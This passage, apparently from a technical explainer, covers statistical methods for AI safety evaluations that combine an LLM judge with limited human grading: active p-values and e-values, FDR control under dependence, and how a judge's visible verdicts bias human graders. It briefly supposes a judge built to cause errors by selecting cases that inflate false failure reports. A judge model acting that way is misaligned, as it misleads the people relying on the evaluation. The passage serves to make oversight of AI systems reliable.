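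A more basic obstacle in the running example is that no single density describes the judge's guesses under the null hypothesis. That hypothesis covers every failure rate from 0 to 5%, and the number of flags has a different distribution at each rate. If an evaluator estimated one density from a mixture of harmless scenarios, the guarantee would not hold for each individual scenario.

### The gene-screen study

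Xu and colleagues applied the density-based method to an experiment that switched genes off in single cells and measured the effect on other genes. The p-value that was easier to compute came from a simple comparison of treated and untreated cells. Hidden differences between cells, such as size, can distort this comparison, and the p-value that was harder to compute came from a method designed to correct for them.

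They estimated the density from 2,000 tests in which they expected no effect, then evaluated the method on 2,300 more such tests and 61 in which they expected an effect. The method queried 34% of the presumed null tests and 72% of those with an expected effect. The cheap p-values for the presumed null tests clustered near zero, as if there were many effects, while the density-based ones were spread almost evenly.

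But both p-values came from the same cells, and their rank correlation was 0.25. The density-based method therefore has no formal guarantee in this study, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge. Some of the presumed null tests may also have contained real effects, which would have distorted the density.

A related simulation suggests that checking a method only at a threshold of 0.05 can miss errors at stricter thresholds. Xu and colleagues generated data with no real effect and again calculated both p-values from the same cells. At 0.05, the density-based method rejected between 4.6% and 5.0% of null hypotheses, within the 5% limit. At 0.001, which is closer to what a long list of tests requires, it rejected 0.28% in the one setting they examined, nearly three times the 0.1% limit. The simulation can't separate the effect of dependence from that of an imperfect density.

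### Learning how the judge and the graders are related

An evaluator could also model the dependence directly. In the joint-law version, people grade a calibration set of scenarios in which the null hypothesis is known to be true. The evaluator uses these grades to learn how $P$ is distributed for each value of $Q$. For a new scenario, the evaluator draws a random number from the distribution for that scenario's $Q$ and reports it as the p-value.

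Under the null hypothesis, this random number has the same relationship to $Q$ as the human p-value would have, so it also has the same overall distribution. It is valid whether or not $P$ and $Q$ are independent, and the new scenario needs no human grading.

But the method depends on calibration data that are correctly labeled and still representative. Xu and colleagues tested it with 5,000 hypotheses, 1,000 calibration pairs and a target FDR of 5%. The FDR was 4.0% with clean calibration data. It rose to 34.6% when a fifth of the calibration cases were real effects that the evaluator had mistaken for nulls, and to 26.8% when the distribution of the cheap p-values under the null hypothesis changed after calibration.

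Both problems are likely in AI evaluation. Establishing that 1,000 scenarios have failure rates below 5% would take more grading than the evaluator was trying to avoid, and the judge's scores may shift with each new model. Even if the method worked, the evaluator would be reporting that a model failed based on a random draw, without anyone having read the outputs.

### What independence is worth after a query

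Kuang and colleagues offer two p-values for a queried case. If $h$ is its query probability and $h_{\max}$ is the largest probability the rule could have assigned to it, the evaluator reports

$$\frac{h}{1-\beta}\,P \ \text{ if } P \text{ and } Q \text{ are independent}, \qquad \frac{h_{\max}}{1-\beta}\,P \ \text{ otherwise}.$$

At $h$ = 0.1 and $\beta$ = 0.5, the first is $0.2P$. The second is up to $2P$, because $h_{\max}$ can be as large as 1. The same human grades therefore yield a p-value up to ten times smaller if the evaluator can assume independence. An evaluator who queries every scenario with probability 0.1 may use $0.2P$ without that assumption, since $h_{\max}$ is then also 0.1, but the judge then no longer guides which scenarios humans grade.

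The smaller p-value is unsafe with a good judge. Suppose the judge copies $P$ exactly, so $Q = P$, and the evaluator sets $h = 0.025/Q$, capped at 1, a natural way to favour promising scenarios. With $\beta = 0.5$, the report after a query is $2hP$. This equals $2 \times 0.025 = 0.05$ when $Q$ is above 0.025, whether $P$ is 0.03 or 0.9, and is smaller when $Q$ is below 0.025. Every scenario that people grade therefore has a reported p-value of at most 0.05.

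The rule queries about 11.7% of null scenarios, and at a threshold of 0.05 the evaluator would falsely reject the null hypothesis in all of those. If the judge's guesses were unrelated to the human p-values, the evaluator would falsely reject it in about 2.5% of null scenarios under the same rule. At a threshold of 0.0001, a similar rule with a perfect judge can produce a false rejection rate more than five times the threshold.

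Kuang and colleagues used the smaller p-value in their genome study because the heart attack and blood pressure studies had recruited different people. They apparently did the same with their hospital data, where the cheap and full p-values came from the same patient's record and differed only in one diagnosis. Independence is hard to defend there, although the measured FDR stayed below the target.

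E-values incur no such penalty for dependence. At $h$ = 0.1 and $\beta$ = 0.5, the evaluator reports $5E$ after a query, however closely the judge's guess follows the human result. The query probability cancels out of the average report, as in the budgeted design, so it doesn't matter that a good judge assigns high probabilities to scenarios with large e-values. It doesn't cancel for p-values, because their validity depends on how often they fall below a threshold, and rescaling a p-value by an amount that depends on $h$ can move it across that threshold.

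For a single scenario, a p-value can give stronger evidence than an e-value. With six failures in 20, the e-value against 50% is 125, so $5E$ is 625, equivalent to a p-value of 0.0016. The binomial p-value is 0.0007 even after doubling, which is stronger evidence. With eight failures, the e-value gives slightly stronger evidence.

### When graders see the judge's verdict first

All these methods assume that the human grades are valid on their own, so none can correct grades that the judge has influenced. For example, suppose the true failure rate is exactly 5% and the judge wrongly flags 5% of the good outputs. If graders see the flags and accept half of the wrong ones, they record a failure rate of about 7.4%. The chance of at least four recorded failures in 20 outputs then rises from 1.6% to 5.5%, and the expected e-value for testing 5% against 50% rises from 1 to about 58. If graders instead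 wrongly pass outputs because the judge cleared them, this reduces power but does not produce false claims of failure.

Experiments show that a model's suggested labels can have a large influence on human labels. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports a pre-registered experiment with 410 annotators and over 7,000 annotations. The main task was to label 200 quotes from community conversations about health and vaccination in New York, using a list of 20 labels, with five annotators per quote. One group worked without help. Three others saw GPT-4's suggested labels, which appeared as plain text for one group, as text marked as coming from AI for another, and already highlighted in the form for the third.

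A majority of annotators applied 40% of the labels GPT-4 suggested for a quote when they could not see the suggestions, and between 81% and 87% when they could. Telling annotators that the suggestions came from AI did not prevent this increase. Annotators were also more confident with suggestions, but no faster.

The effect on a judge's measured accuracy is more worrying for anyone checking it. Schroeder and colleagues scored GPT-4 against the human majority with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of a model's labels that are right with the share of correct labels it finds. The same GPT-4 labels scored 0.47 against the unaided annotators and 0.79 against those who had seen its suggestions as text. An evaluator who used the second set of grades to calibrate a judge would count too few disagreements and trust too many of its verdicts.

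The suggestions also changed how common some labels appeared to be. One label was for people who based their vaccine decisions on data. Unaided annotators applied it to four quotes, while those who saw text suggestions applied it to 19. The annotators were crowdworkers doing a subjective task, and their agreement was low to medium, so experts applying a clear safety rubric may be harder to sway. But many judgements about AI behaviour are also subjective, such as whether an agent did more than its user wanted.

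In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) studied a task with firmer answers, checking facts in sentences written by Google's Gemini models. They compared ten groups of raters, averaging about 72 people each. One group worked unaided, and the others saw different parts of an AI fact-checker's output. The main analysis covered the kind of cases that selective judging passes to people, 280 sentences on which the fact-checker had low confidence and was right only about 60% of the time.

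When the fact-checker was wrong, raters who saw its evidence, reasoning and verdict were significantly less accurate than unaided raters. Showing the verdict with a confidence score had a similar effect. Raters who saw only its search results and quoted evidence were right 64.0% of the time in these cases, compared with 61.5% for unaided raters, a difference that could be chance. When the fact-checker was right, this evidence alone raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%.

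How the judge's verdict is presented can also affect how much effort it takes to disagree. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), annotators reviewed labels already filled in by an automated system. They were less likely to change a label when correcting it took extra work. Annotators who were more sceptical of AI overlooked fewer of the system's errors.

### Keeping the judge's verdict from the graders

The simplest precaution is to hide the judge's scores, explanations and highlighted passages until graders have recorded a verdict. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a multilingual study of what a text reveals about its speaker, did this for a set of over 10,000 annotations. Comparing the annotators' work with the model's afterwards was still useful, because the model had sometimes found things the annotators had missed.

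An evaluator can use such a comparison to correct mistakes but should keep the original verdicts for the statistical test. In *WhoSaidIt*, an expert later re-examined a subset focused on disagreements, and the revised labels became the reference for further analysis. This kind of review can fix human oversights, but it leaves out most cases where the annotator and the model made the same mistake, so it can make the model look more accurate than it is. Re-examining a random sample of agreements as well, without showing the expert either earlier verdict, would reveal how many shared mistakes remain.

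Under the plain filter, graders who know that they receive only flagged scenarios can infer that the judge found each one suspicious, even if its score is hidden. The evaluator can avoid this by mixing in unflagged scenarios, shuffling the order and presenting every scenario in the same format. The earlier design, which grades the top 70 scenarios and a random 30 of the other 930, already provides such a mixture, as long as nobody tells the graders which group a scenario belongs to. The expert check of *ScopeBench* in the opening section used both such a mixture and hidden verdicts.

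The judge can also influence human grades through the grading instructions. If the evaluator studies the judge's mistakes and then rewrites the rubric so that borderline flags count as failures, graders will agree with the judge more often, even without seeing its output. The evaluator should settle the rubric before comparing the judge's verdicts with the human grades. The expert in *WhoSaidIt* analysed the model's recurring errors, but this analysis did not change the annotation guidelines or the model's prompts.

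Complete blinding may be impractical when a transcript runs to hundreds of pages and graders need help finding the relevant parts. The fact-checking experiment suggests giving them evidence without a verdict. The judge would still choose which passages they see, so graders should also have the full transcript and get the same kind of help with unflagged cases. The benefit may also be temporary. When Jain and colleagues repeated the experiment with raters who had more practice, evidence alone no longer improved accuracy, and showing the full output with verdicts and confidence made raters less accurate overall than working unaided.

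## Keeping the false discovery rate when many scenarios are tested at once

Even if the evidence about each scenario is valid on its own, the list of failures can have too high a false discovery rate (FDR), because the FDR can also depend on how the results of all 1,000 scenarios are related. e-BH keeps the FDR at or below the chosen level α however the results are related. BH guarantees this only with a stricter setting or an assumption about the results that evaluators can rarely check.

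### Why results for different scenarios are linked

Results from different scenarios can be statistically independent even though they all come from one model. If each scenario has a fixed failure rate and the model generates every output independently, an unlucky batch of outputs in one scenario does not make an unlucky batch in another more likely. This holds even though similar prompts tend to have similar failure rates. The results become dependent if scenarios share outputs, an agent keeps a memory between runs, or the developer updates the model halfway through the test.

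Graders and the judge also make results from different scenarios dependent. A grader who reads an ambiguous rule strictly will record more failures in every scenario they handle. If the judge misreads a phrase that occurs in 50 prompts, it raises the query probability for all 50. With a fixed budget, each query used on one scenario leaves fewer for the others. Xu, Wang and Ramdas point out that results also become dependent when earlier results influence what people sample next or when they stop.

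Dependence between tests can make errors less common. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) compares four models in pairs, which takes six tests. With no real differences between the models and each test run at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false claim was about 19% in the paper's simulation, compared with 26% if the tests were independent. But an evaluator seldom knows the form of the dependence well enough to rely on a lower error rate.

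### Why e-BH allows any dependence

Suppose a list contains r scenarios, and every one of them has an e-value of at least $K/(\alpha r)$. Statisticians call such a list self-consistent, and e-BH always returns the longest one. Each false discovery on it adds $1/r$ to the false discovery proportion (FDP). Since $E_i \ge K/(\alpha r)$ for every scenario on the list, $1/r$ is at most $\alpha E_i/K$. If $\mathcal{N}$ is the set of scenarios where the null hypothesis is true, then

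$$\text{FDP} \le \frac{\alpha}{K}\sum_{i \in \mathcal{N}} E_i, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \text{FDR} \le \frac{\alpha}{K}\sum_{i \in \mathcal{N}} \mathbb{E}[E_i] \le \alpha\,\frac{|\mathcal{N}|}{K} \le \alpha.$$

The proof makes no assumption about dependence, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values even when the terms are dependent. It therefore covers active e-BH, which applies e-BH to the active e-values. It also covers the e-value filter, which only replaces some e-values with zero.

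The FDR guarantee holds as long as the expected e-values of the true nulls total at most K, even if some individual e-values are invalid (*A General Stability Approach to False Discovery Rate Control*, 2025). An evaluator can use this to favour important scenarios. For example, if 100 of the 1,000 scenarios concern severe harms, the evaluator could decide in advance to multiply their e-values by 5 and the other 900 by 5/9. The multipliers add up to 1,000, so the FDR is still at most α. Seven failures in 20 outputs would then give a severe scenario an e-value of about 11,900 instead of 2,400, which is enough to count as a discovery even if no other scenario does.

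*Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses e-BH for AI evaluation because behaviours may be correlated in unknown ways. In the paper, language-model agents searched for patterns in other models' behaviour, such as writing longer recipes in French than in English. The agents' untested reports had an FDR between about 0.4 and 0.95. Testing the reports on fresh outputs and applying e-BH at α = 0.1 lowered the FDR to around the target, but reduced true discoveries by 36% on average.

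The measured FDR still exceeded the target in some cases. It was 0.29 for one of the search methods on a task about whether image models mostly draw right-handed people. Madras and colleagues suggest that some of the agents' hypotheses may not have been properly testable. The proof allows any dependence between tests, but it requires each test to be valid.

### What dependence does to BH

BH keeps the FDR at α if the p-values are independent or positively dependent, which roughly means that a small p-value in one scenario never makes large ones elsewhere more likely. Under arbitrary dependence the FDR can be much higher. A false discovery on a list of k scenarios adds $1/k$ to the FDP and needs a p-value of at most $\alpha k/K$. In the worst case, the list is always just long enough to include it. A p-value spread evenly between 0 and 1 falls between $\alpha(k-1)/K$ and $\alpha k/K$ with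 probability $\alpha/K$, and then adds $1/k$. Adding this up over every k and over at most K true nulls gives

$$\text{FDR} \le \alpha\left(1 + \frac12 + \frac13 + \dots + \frac1K\right).$$

For K = 1,000, the sum in brackets is about 7.49. The Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure (BY) divides α by this sum and runs BH at the resulting level, which guarantees an FDR of at most α under any dependence among the p-values.

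Xu and colleagues prove the following bounds for active BH, which applies BH to active p-values. The first column describes the p-values we would get if humans graded every scenario, not the active p-values the evaluator reports. "Negatively dependent" here means that true-null p-values are no more likely to be small together than if they were independent.

| Human p-values across scenarios | Bound on the FDR | At α = 0.1, K = 1,000 | Level that guarantees 0.1 |
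|---|---|---|---|
| Independent or positively dependent | α(1 + ln(1/α)) | 0.33 | 0.020 |
| Negatively dependent | α(3.18 + ln(1/α)) | 0.55 | 0.013 |
| Arbitrarily dependent | α(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K) | 0.75 | 0.013 |

For comparison, active e-BH at α = 0.1 guarantees 0.1 in all these cases.

The proof for the top row replaces each active p-value with the lower bound that earlier showed it to be valid, $\min(U_i/\gamma,\,P_i/(1-\gamma))$, which depends on the coin's random number $U_i$ but not on the judge. If BH at any level x received only the replacements for true nulls, it would make a discovery with probability at most x. A theorem by the statistician Weijie Su turns this into a bound for any self-consistent list:

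$$\text{FDR} \le \alpha + \alpha\int_\alpha^1 \frac{x}{x^2}\,dx = \alpha\left(1 + \ln\frac1\alpha\right).$$

The p-value version of the filter has the same three bounds, and an example shows how the extra error can arise. Suppose 50 scenarios contain real failures with p-values near zero, and the smallest p-value among the other 950 is 0.0002. If people graded everything, BH at α = 0.1 would list the 50 real failures and about five false ones. A judge designed to cause errors, with access to the human p-values, could instead select only the scenario at 0.0002 and one real failure. The limit for two discoveries is 0.0002, so both pass and half the reported failures are false. With e-values, such selection cannot raise the FDR above α, because the bound on the FDP holds for every self-consistent list.

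Xu, Wang and Ramdas note that the FDR of self-consistent lists comes arbitrarily close to the limits for positive and arbitrary dependence under some distributions. Xu and colleagues leave open whether the bound in the top row could be lowered to α for active BH itself.

### How active p-values lose positive dependence

Independent human p-values can produce active p-values that are neither independent nor positively dependent, so we can't assume that BH needs no correction. Xu and colleagues give an example with two scenarios. The null hypothesis is true in both, and their human p-values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. The judge picks one scenario at random and gives it a guess of Q = 0 and the other Q = 1.

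With γ = 0.5, people always grade the scenario with Q = 0, and the evaluator reports 2P. They grade the other with probability one half, and the evaluator reports 2P if they do and 1 if they don't. (In this example 2P may exceed 1.)

| Judge's guesses | Chance that the first report is at most 1/2 | Chance that the first report is at most 1 | Chance that the second report exceeds 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
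| First scenario 0, second 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 7/8 |
| First scenario 1, second 0 | 1/8 | 3/4 | 3/4 |

A first report of at most 1/2 is twice as likely when the judge suspects the first scenario. Given such a report, the chance that the second exceeds 1/2 is therefore (2 × 7/8 + 3/4)/3, or 5/6. Given only that the first report is at most 1, the chance is 4/5. Under positive dependence, the chance would stay the same or rise as the limit on the first report went from 1/2 to 1. Here it falls, because a small first report makes it more likely that the judge suspected the first scenario and so did not suspect the second.

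This rules out the usual proof for BH, but BH does not necessarily make too many errors. In this example, it makes a false claim in only 3.75% of runs at α = 0.1.

The counterexample undermines an argument in the hospital study by Kuang and colleagues, which used BH at α = 0.1. They expected the active p-values for different patients to be positively dependent because the exact ones are, and each active p-value should be highly correlated with its exact version. In the counterexample, each graded scenario's report is exactly twice its human p-value, yet the reports are not positively dependent. High correlation between each patient's active and exact p-values therefore does not ensure positive dependence across patients. Without that dependence, the usual theorem does not guarantee an FDR of at most 10% in the study.

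The study also used exact-budget sampling, which the two milder bounds in the table do not cover. The proofs of those bounds require an independent random number for each scenario, but exact-budget sampling uses one random number for all the draws, so the draws are linked even if the human p-values are independent. Each active p-value is still valid on its own if the evaluator uses the version that allows dependence between judge and grade. BY therefore controls the false discovery rate, as does e-BH with e-values. Kuang and colleagues used both procedures in their simulations, and BY in their genome study.

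### What the stricter levels cost

In the running example, a guarantee usually requires about one more failure per scenario. The table gives the number of failures in 20 outputs that a queried scenario needs, with γ = 0.5. The evaluator reports 2P for the p-value procedures and, for e-BH, half the e-value computed against a failure rate of 50%.

| Scenarios that qualify together | BH at 0.1 | BH at 0.020, or BY | e-BH at 0.1 |
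|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| 10 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| 50 | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| 100 | 5 | 6 | 7 |

BY sometimes needs one fewer failure than e-BH, but most evaluators will care more about how many scenarios go to graders, which here is about 729 with the p-value version of the query rule and about 24 with the e-value version.

The figures of 0.33, 0.55 and 0.75 are worst-case upper limits, not observed error rates. When outputs and judge errors are independent, active BH at α = 0.1 finds between 11 and 12 of the 20 bad scenarios in the running example. Its actual FDR is roughly 0.02%, because scenarios with a 2% failure rate almost never produce six failures in 20. If all 980 harmless scenarios failed exactly 5% of the time, the FDR would still be just under 3%. An evaluator who runs BH at 0.1 will probably make few false claims, but can't guarantee that the FDR is at most 10%.

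### What a controlled FDR does not promise

Because the FDR is an average, the false discovery proportion (FDP) of a single list can be much higher. If the model stays within the tolerated rate in every scenario, any list that isn't empty is entirely false. An FDR of 10% then means one run in ten produces such a list. More generally, at that FDR, the chance that at least half of a list is false can be as high as 20%. Madras and colleagues found the FDP so variable and skewed that estimating its average was expensive. They checked each discovery with 100 fresh queries, and an evaluator publishing a single list could do the same.

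Scenarios missing from the list are not necessarily safe. In the running example, e-BH finds about 8 of the 20 bad scenarios and misses the other 12. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) makes a similar distinction between failing to confirm an error pattern and showing that none exists. Its audit method, which compares candidate patterns with decoys and checks the survivors on held-out data, reported no patterns on two public benchmarks.

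To claim that a scenario is safe, the evaluator must reverse the test and take a failure rate of at least 5% as the null hypothesis. Twenty outputs without a failure are then weak evidence, because a model that fails 5% of the time produces such a batch 36% of the time. For a single scenario, a p-value below 0.05 requires 59 outputs without a failure.

The guarantee also applies only to the full list. In the opening section's example with five scenarios, e-BH made three discoveries, with e-values of 60, 30 and 18. The last one would have needed an e-value of 50 to be claimed on its own. If a report highlights only the most alarming entries, most of those could be false even though the full list meets its target.

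Including obvious failures can let weaker evidence count as a discovery. If the evaluator includes 90 scenarios in which the model is already known to fail, the threshold for one more discovery drops from 10,000 to about 110. The expected share of false claims on the whole list is still at most 10%, but the share among the new findings could be much higher. An evaluator can avoid this by testing known failures separately.

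### Adding scenarios over time

e-BH requires the number of scenarios, K, to be fixed in advance, but evaluators often add scenarios after an incident or because earlier results suggested where to look. Suppose an evaluator reruns e-BH after each new scenario, setting K to the number so far, and stops at the first discovery. Suppose also that the null hypothesis is true for every scenario, and that the e-value of scenario t is 10t with probability 1/(10t) and zero otherwise. These e-values are valid, and any nonzero one counts as a discovery at α = 0.1. Over 1,000 scenarios, the evaluator makes a false discovery in 53% of runs.

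The simplest solution is to set a maximum number of scenarios and give each unused place an e-value of zero. Setting the maximum too high reduces power. An evaluator who allows for 5,000 scenarios but tests only 1,000 needs e-values five times as large as with a maximum of 1,000.

Without a maximum, the evaluator can divide the error allowance in advance, giving scenario t a share $\gamma_t$ such that all the shares add up to at most 1. (These shares are unrelated to the γ in the query rule.) The e-LOND procedure of Xu and Ramdas claims a failure in scenario t if

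$$E_t \ge \frac{1}{\alpha\,\gamma_t\,(r+1)},$$

where r is the number of earlier discoveries. It keeps the FDR at or below α at every point in time, under any dependence. With shares of $1/(t(t+1))$ and no discoveries so far, the threshold at α = 0.1 is 20 for the first scenario, 1,100 for the tenth and about 10 million for the thousandth. For e-values against 50%, this means going from six failures in 20 outputs to ten. Nine earlier discoveries would reduce the last threshold to about 1 million.

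e-LOND also makes each decision immediately and never revises it, which makes sense for a fraud alarm but is seldom necessary when evaluating a model. A procedure called online e-BH lets earlier scenarios join the list later. At any time, it takes the longest list on which every scenario's e-value is at least $1/(\alpha\gamma_t r)$, where r is now the length of that list. By the same argument as for ordinary e-BH,

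$$\text{FDP} \le \alpha \sum_{t \in \mathcal{N}} \gamma_t E_t.$$

The right-hand side is the same whenever the evaluator looks, so it also bounds the highest FDP the list ever reaches. The expected value of the right-hand side is at most α, so the expected highest FDP is too. Xu, Fischer and Ramdas (2026) call this expectation the SupFDR in *Improving online FDR procedures via online analogs of e-closure and compound e-values*. The evaluator may therefore stop adding scenarios at any time, even right after a discovery, and the FDR will still be at most α.

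They also improve e-LOND by letting later scenarios use evidence that earlier ones don't need for their own discoveries. On records of New York taxi demand, the new version made 16 discoveries within known unusual periods, compared with 8 for e-LOND. The gain would be small in the running example because harmless scenarios usually have e-values near zero, which leaves almost no spare evidence. With equal shares and eight discoveries, thresholds would fall by only about 2%.

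Other online methods gain power by assuming more. *e-GAI* (2025) adjusts the allowance as results arrive, but requires each new e-value to be valid given everything that came before. Generating new outputs independently for each scenario meets this condition, even if earlier failures inspired the scenario. Reusing the outputs that inspired the scenario violates this condition and can make even a single e-value invalid. When Madras and colleagues added e-BH to existing search methods, they used half their queries to find candidate behaviours and the other half to generate new outputs for testing them.

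They also developed DISCO, which runs e-BH with the number of hypotheses actually tested. To make this safe, DISCO hides most of the evidence from the search and stops testing a hypothesis once its e-value is high enough or after a set number of rounds. On text tasks, it made 7.1 verified discoveries on average, compared with 4.4 for a similar method that fixed a maximum number of hypotheses in advance. But its guarantee has about a 3% chance of failing, and it requires a known distribution for the p-values under the null hypothesis. The running example has no such distribution, which was also an obstacle to using the density-based p-value.

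## How accurate the judge must be to save human grading

Even with a bad judge, active e-BH and the filter keep the false discovery rate within its limit, but they can waste the grading budget and miss most of the failures. How much human work a judge saves depends on how often it misses bad scenarios, how often it flags harmless ones, and how rare the bad ones are.

### How many reported failures can go ungraded

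The active e-value of Xu and colleagues leaves a promising scenario ungraded with probability $\gamma/F$, and the evaluator then reports the judge's guess $F$. Under e-BH, a scenario on a list of $r$ discoveries needs an e-value of at least $K/(\alpha r)$. Since $r$ cannot exceed $K$, the threshold is never below $1/\alpha$. Any scenario that could count as a failure on the judge's word alone therefore has $F \ge 1/\alpha$, and

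$$\Pr(\text{no query}) = \frac{\gamma}{F} \le \gamma\alpha.$$

At $\gamma$ = 0.5 and $\alpha$ = 0.1, a discovery goes ungraded at most 5% of the time. The chance is usually far smaller, because real lists of discoveries are short. With 45 discoveries among 1,000 scenarios, the threshold is 222, and a scenario that meets it goes ungraded at most 0.2% of the time. The p-value version has the same 5% limit, because BH never accepts a p-value above $\alpha$, and a scenario with a guessed p-value of $Q$ goes ungraded with probability $\gamma Q$.

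A similar limit applies to the list as a whole. Each ungraded discovery adds $1/r$ to the ungraded share of the list, and $1/r$ is at most $\alpha F_i/K$. If $T_i$ is 1 when people grade scenario $i$ and 0 otherwise,

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{ungraded share of the list}] \le \frac{\alpha}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \mathbb{E}\big[(1-T_i)F_i\big] \le \gamma\alpha.$$

The last step uses the bound of $\gamma$ on unqueried outcomes, the same bound that makes the active e-value valid. So, on average, people have graded at least 95% of the reported failures.

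A more accurate judge does not raise this limit, because the method does not assume that the judge is accurate. Kuang and colleagues' theorem on active e-values implies a similar limit, $\beta\alpha$, for any rule that assumes nothing about the judge. Raising $\beta$ towards 1 raises the limit towards 10% in this example, but the human evidence then has almost no weight.

An evaluator needs some knowledge of the judge to report more failures without grading them. Selective judging and the density-based p-value both use such knowledge. If the judge's guesses behave like perfect p-values under the null hypothesis, the density-based method can skip all human grading.

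Without such knowledge, the savings come from scenarios the judge does not flag. If 50 of the 1,000 scenarios are bad, people still have to grade about 50 scenarios, or 1,000 of the 20,000 outputs, even with a perfect judge.

### Missed failures and false flags

Suppose a judge flags 100 of the 1,000 scenarios and catches 45 of the 50 bad ones. People who grade the flagged 100 reach 45 bad scenarios. People who grade a random 100 reach about five, and they would have to grade 900 to expect 45. The judge has reduced the work from 18,000 outputs to 2,000, a factor of nine. The general formula is

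$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{share of bad scenarios among those flagged}}{\text{share of bad scenarios overall}} = \frac{\text{sensitivity}}{\text{share flagged}},$$

which here is 0.45/0.05, or 0.9/0.1.

The gain is at most one divided by the overall share of bad cases, so it can't exceed 20 in this example. When failures are common, even an excellent judge saves little. In *SAFE-Teen*, Mock, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language-model judge score 32,555 simulated conversations between teenagers and chatbots against a list of safety criteria. The chatbots failed 43.3% of the criteria, or 24.9% when their instructions included the user's age and asked for extra care. At those rates, people grading cases chosen by a perfect judge would find only 2.3 or 4 times as many failures per case as people grading a random selection.

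Missed failures reduce power, and false flags add to the grading. If the judge caught only 30 of the 50 bad scenarios, with the same 55 false flags, people would grade 85 scenarios and reach 30 bad ones. Further work on the flagged scenarios would not recover the other 20. If the judge still caught 45 but raised 110 false flags, people would have to grade 155 scenarios to reach the same 45, which is 1,100 more outputs than with 55 false flags. With a fixed budget, false flags also reduce power, since a random 100 of those 155 scenarios would include only about 29 bad ones.

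Grading a bad scenario doesn't guarantee a discovery, because its 20 outputs may contain too few failures. If bad scenarios fail 30% of the time and harmless ones 2%, the judge from the opening example puts about 45 of the 50 bad scenarios in its top 100. The next table shows the effect of making that judge worse in different ways. In every case, people grade 100 scenarios, and the evaluator runs e-BH at $\alpha$ = 0.1 with e-values against a failure rate of 50%.

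| Judge | Bad scenarios graded, of 50 | Failures reported |
|---|---|---|
| Flags 90% of bad outputs and 5% of good ones | 45 | 20 |
| Flags 20% of good outputs instead of 5% | 34 | 18 |
| Flags 50% of bad outputs instead of 90% | 32 | 16 |
| Never flags a bad output in half of the bad scenarios | 24 | 10 |
| No judge, random 100 scenarios | 5 | 2 |

Grading all 20,000 outputs would also yield about 20 discoveries, so the first judge loses almost nothing, as in the earlier example with 20 bad scenarios. (The last row includes the tenfold multiplier that random selection allows.)

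A judge that misses half of all bad outputs at random still leads to 16 discoveries, because its errors partly cancel over 20 outputs and the scenarios with the most failures still stand out. But if the same number of misses were concentrated in particular scenarios, for instance because the judge cannot read a language, the evaluator would find only half as many failures as with the original judge. Both judges have the same average sensitivity, so evaluators also need to know whether a judge's misses cluster.

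### When the judge points the wrong way

Xu and colleagues ran simulations with 5,000 hypotheses, a fifth of which were real effects, to measure how much a misleading proxy can reduce power at a target FDR of 5%. The informative proxy tended to give real effects smaller p-values, and the misleading one gave them larger p-values. For each proxy, the baseline queried hypotheses at random, with the same expected number of queries as the proxy-guided method, and gave every unqueried hypothesis a p-value of 1. These are the results for active BH at $\gamma$ = 0.9.

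| Proxy | Share of hypotheses queried | Power with the proxy | Power with random querying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informative | 63.5% | 59.9% | 52.7% |
| Misleading | 46.5% | 5.3% | 37.1% |

Using the misleading proxy to choose queries gave one-seventh of the power that random querying would have had. The FDR stayed under control, so the researchers could not have detected the loss from the list of discoveries.

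The gain from the informative proxy is small partly because random querying already reached 63.5% of the real effects, which leaves little room for improvement. At $\gamma$ = 0.9, the active method also multiplies every queried p-value by 10, whereas the random method leaves it unchanged. The random method could even have done slightly better, since multiplying a p-value by 0.635 is still valid when its hypothesis is queried with a fixed probability of 0.635. A judge should have a larger advantage over random querying when failures are rare and the budget covers only a tenth of the scenarios, as in the table of judges above.

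The e-value version can fail more completely, because it never queries the hypotheses with the lowest guesses. With the misleading proxy and a $\gamma$ tuned on a pilot sample of 200, it queried 59% of the hypotheses, including the pilot, and found 0.2% of the real effects. With a proxy that favoured real effects no more often than null ones, it queried 74% and found 29%. Xu and colleagues suggest using any available pilot data to compare the guided rule with random querying at the same expected budget before relying on the judge.

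### The case that judges save little

Sceptics argue that even a good judge can't replace much human grading. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, put a number on this for estimates of a model's average score. They consider an evaluator who has a random sample of human grades, as many pass-or-fail verdicts from a judge as they like, and a method that corrects the judge's bias. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human grades, the judge can make $n$ human grades worth at most

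$$\frac{n}{1-\rho^2}$$

grades. No unbiased estimator can do better without modelling individual prompts.

Their main theorem applies when the model passes at least as often as the judge agrees with the human grade. If the judge agrees at least half the time, $\rho^2$ is at most 0.5, so the judge can at most double the value of the human grades, however many outputs it scores.

Safety evaluations easily meet this condition. A program that passes every output agrees with people exactly as often as the model passes, so a judge meets the condition whenever it agrees with people no more often than that program does. In the example with 50 bad scenarios, the judge misses five and wrongly flags 55, so it is right on 94% of scenarios, while the program would be right on the 95% that are harmless. The judge's $\rho^2$ is about 0.37, so for estimating the share of bad scenarios, each human grade is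 worth at most 1.6 grades without the judge, but for finding bad scenarios the gain is ninefold.

The contrast is sharper for a judge that flags all 50 bad scenarios and 50 harmless ones. It reduces the number of human grades needed to estimate the share by at most a factor of 1.9, but people can find every bad scenario by grading 100 instead of 1,000. Harmless scenarios are as informative as bad ones when estimating the share, and the judge helps only by predicting how the grades vary. But grading a harmless scenario adds nothing to a list of bad ones, so the judge helps with a search by letting people skip most harmless scenarios. The theorem does not cover the savings in a search.

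Even for estimates, the limit of two assumes that every output is equally likely to go to graders. In the earlier example of an overall failure rate, varying that probability cut the variance to about a third at the same cost. The limit is also higher when the judge makes fewer mistakes than the model, and Dorner and colleagues show that it rises to four if the judge makes half as many.

In the paper's experiments on multiple-choice questions and chatbot comparisons, the possible gain from pass-or-fail verdicts exceeded a factor of two only when leading models of 2024 judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B. Judges have improved since then, but so have the models they judge. Newer judges do not make the theorem obsolete, because it depends on how a judge compares with the model it judges.

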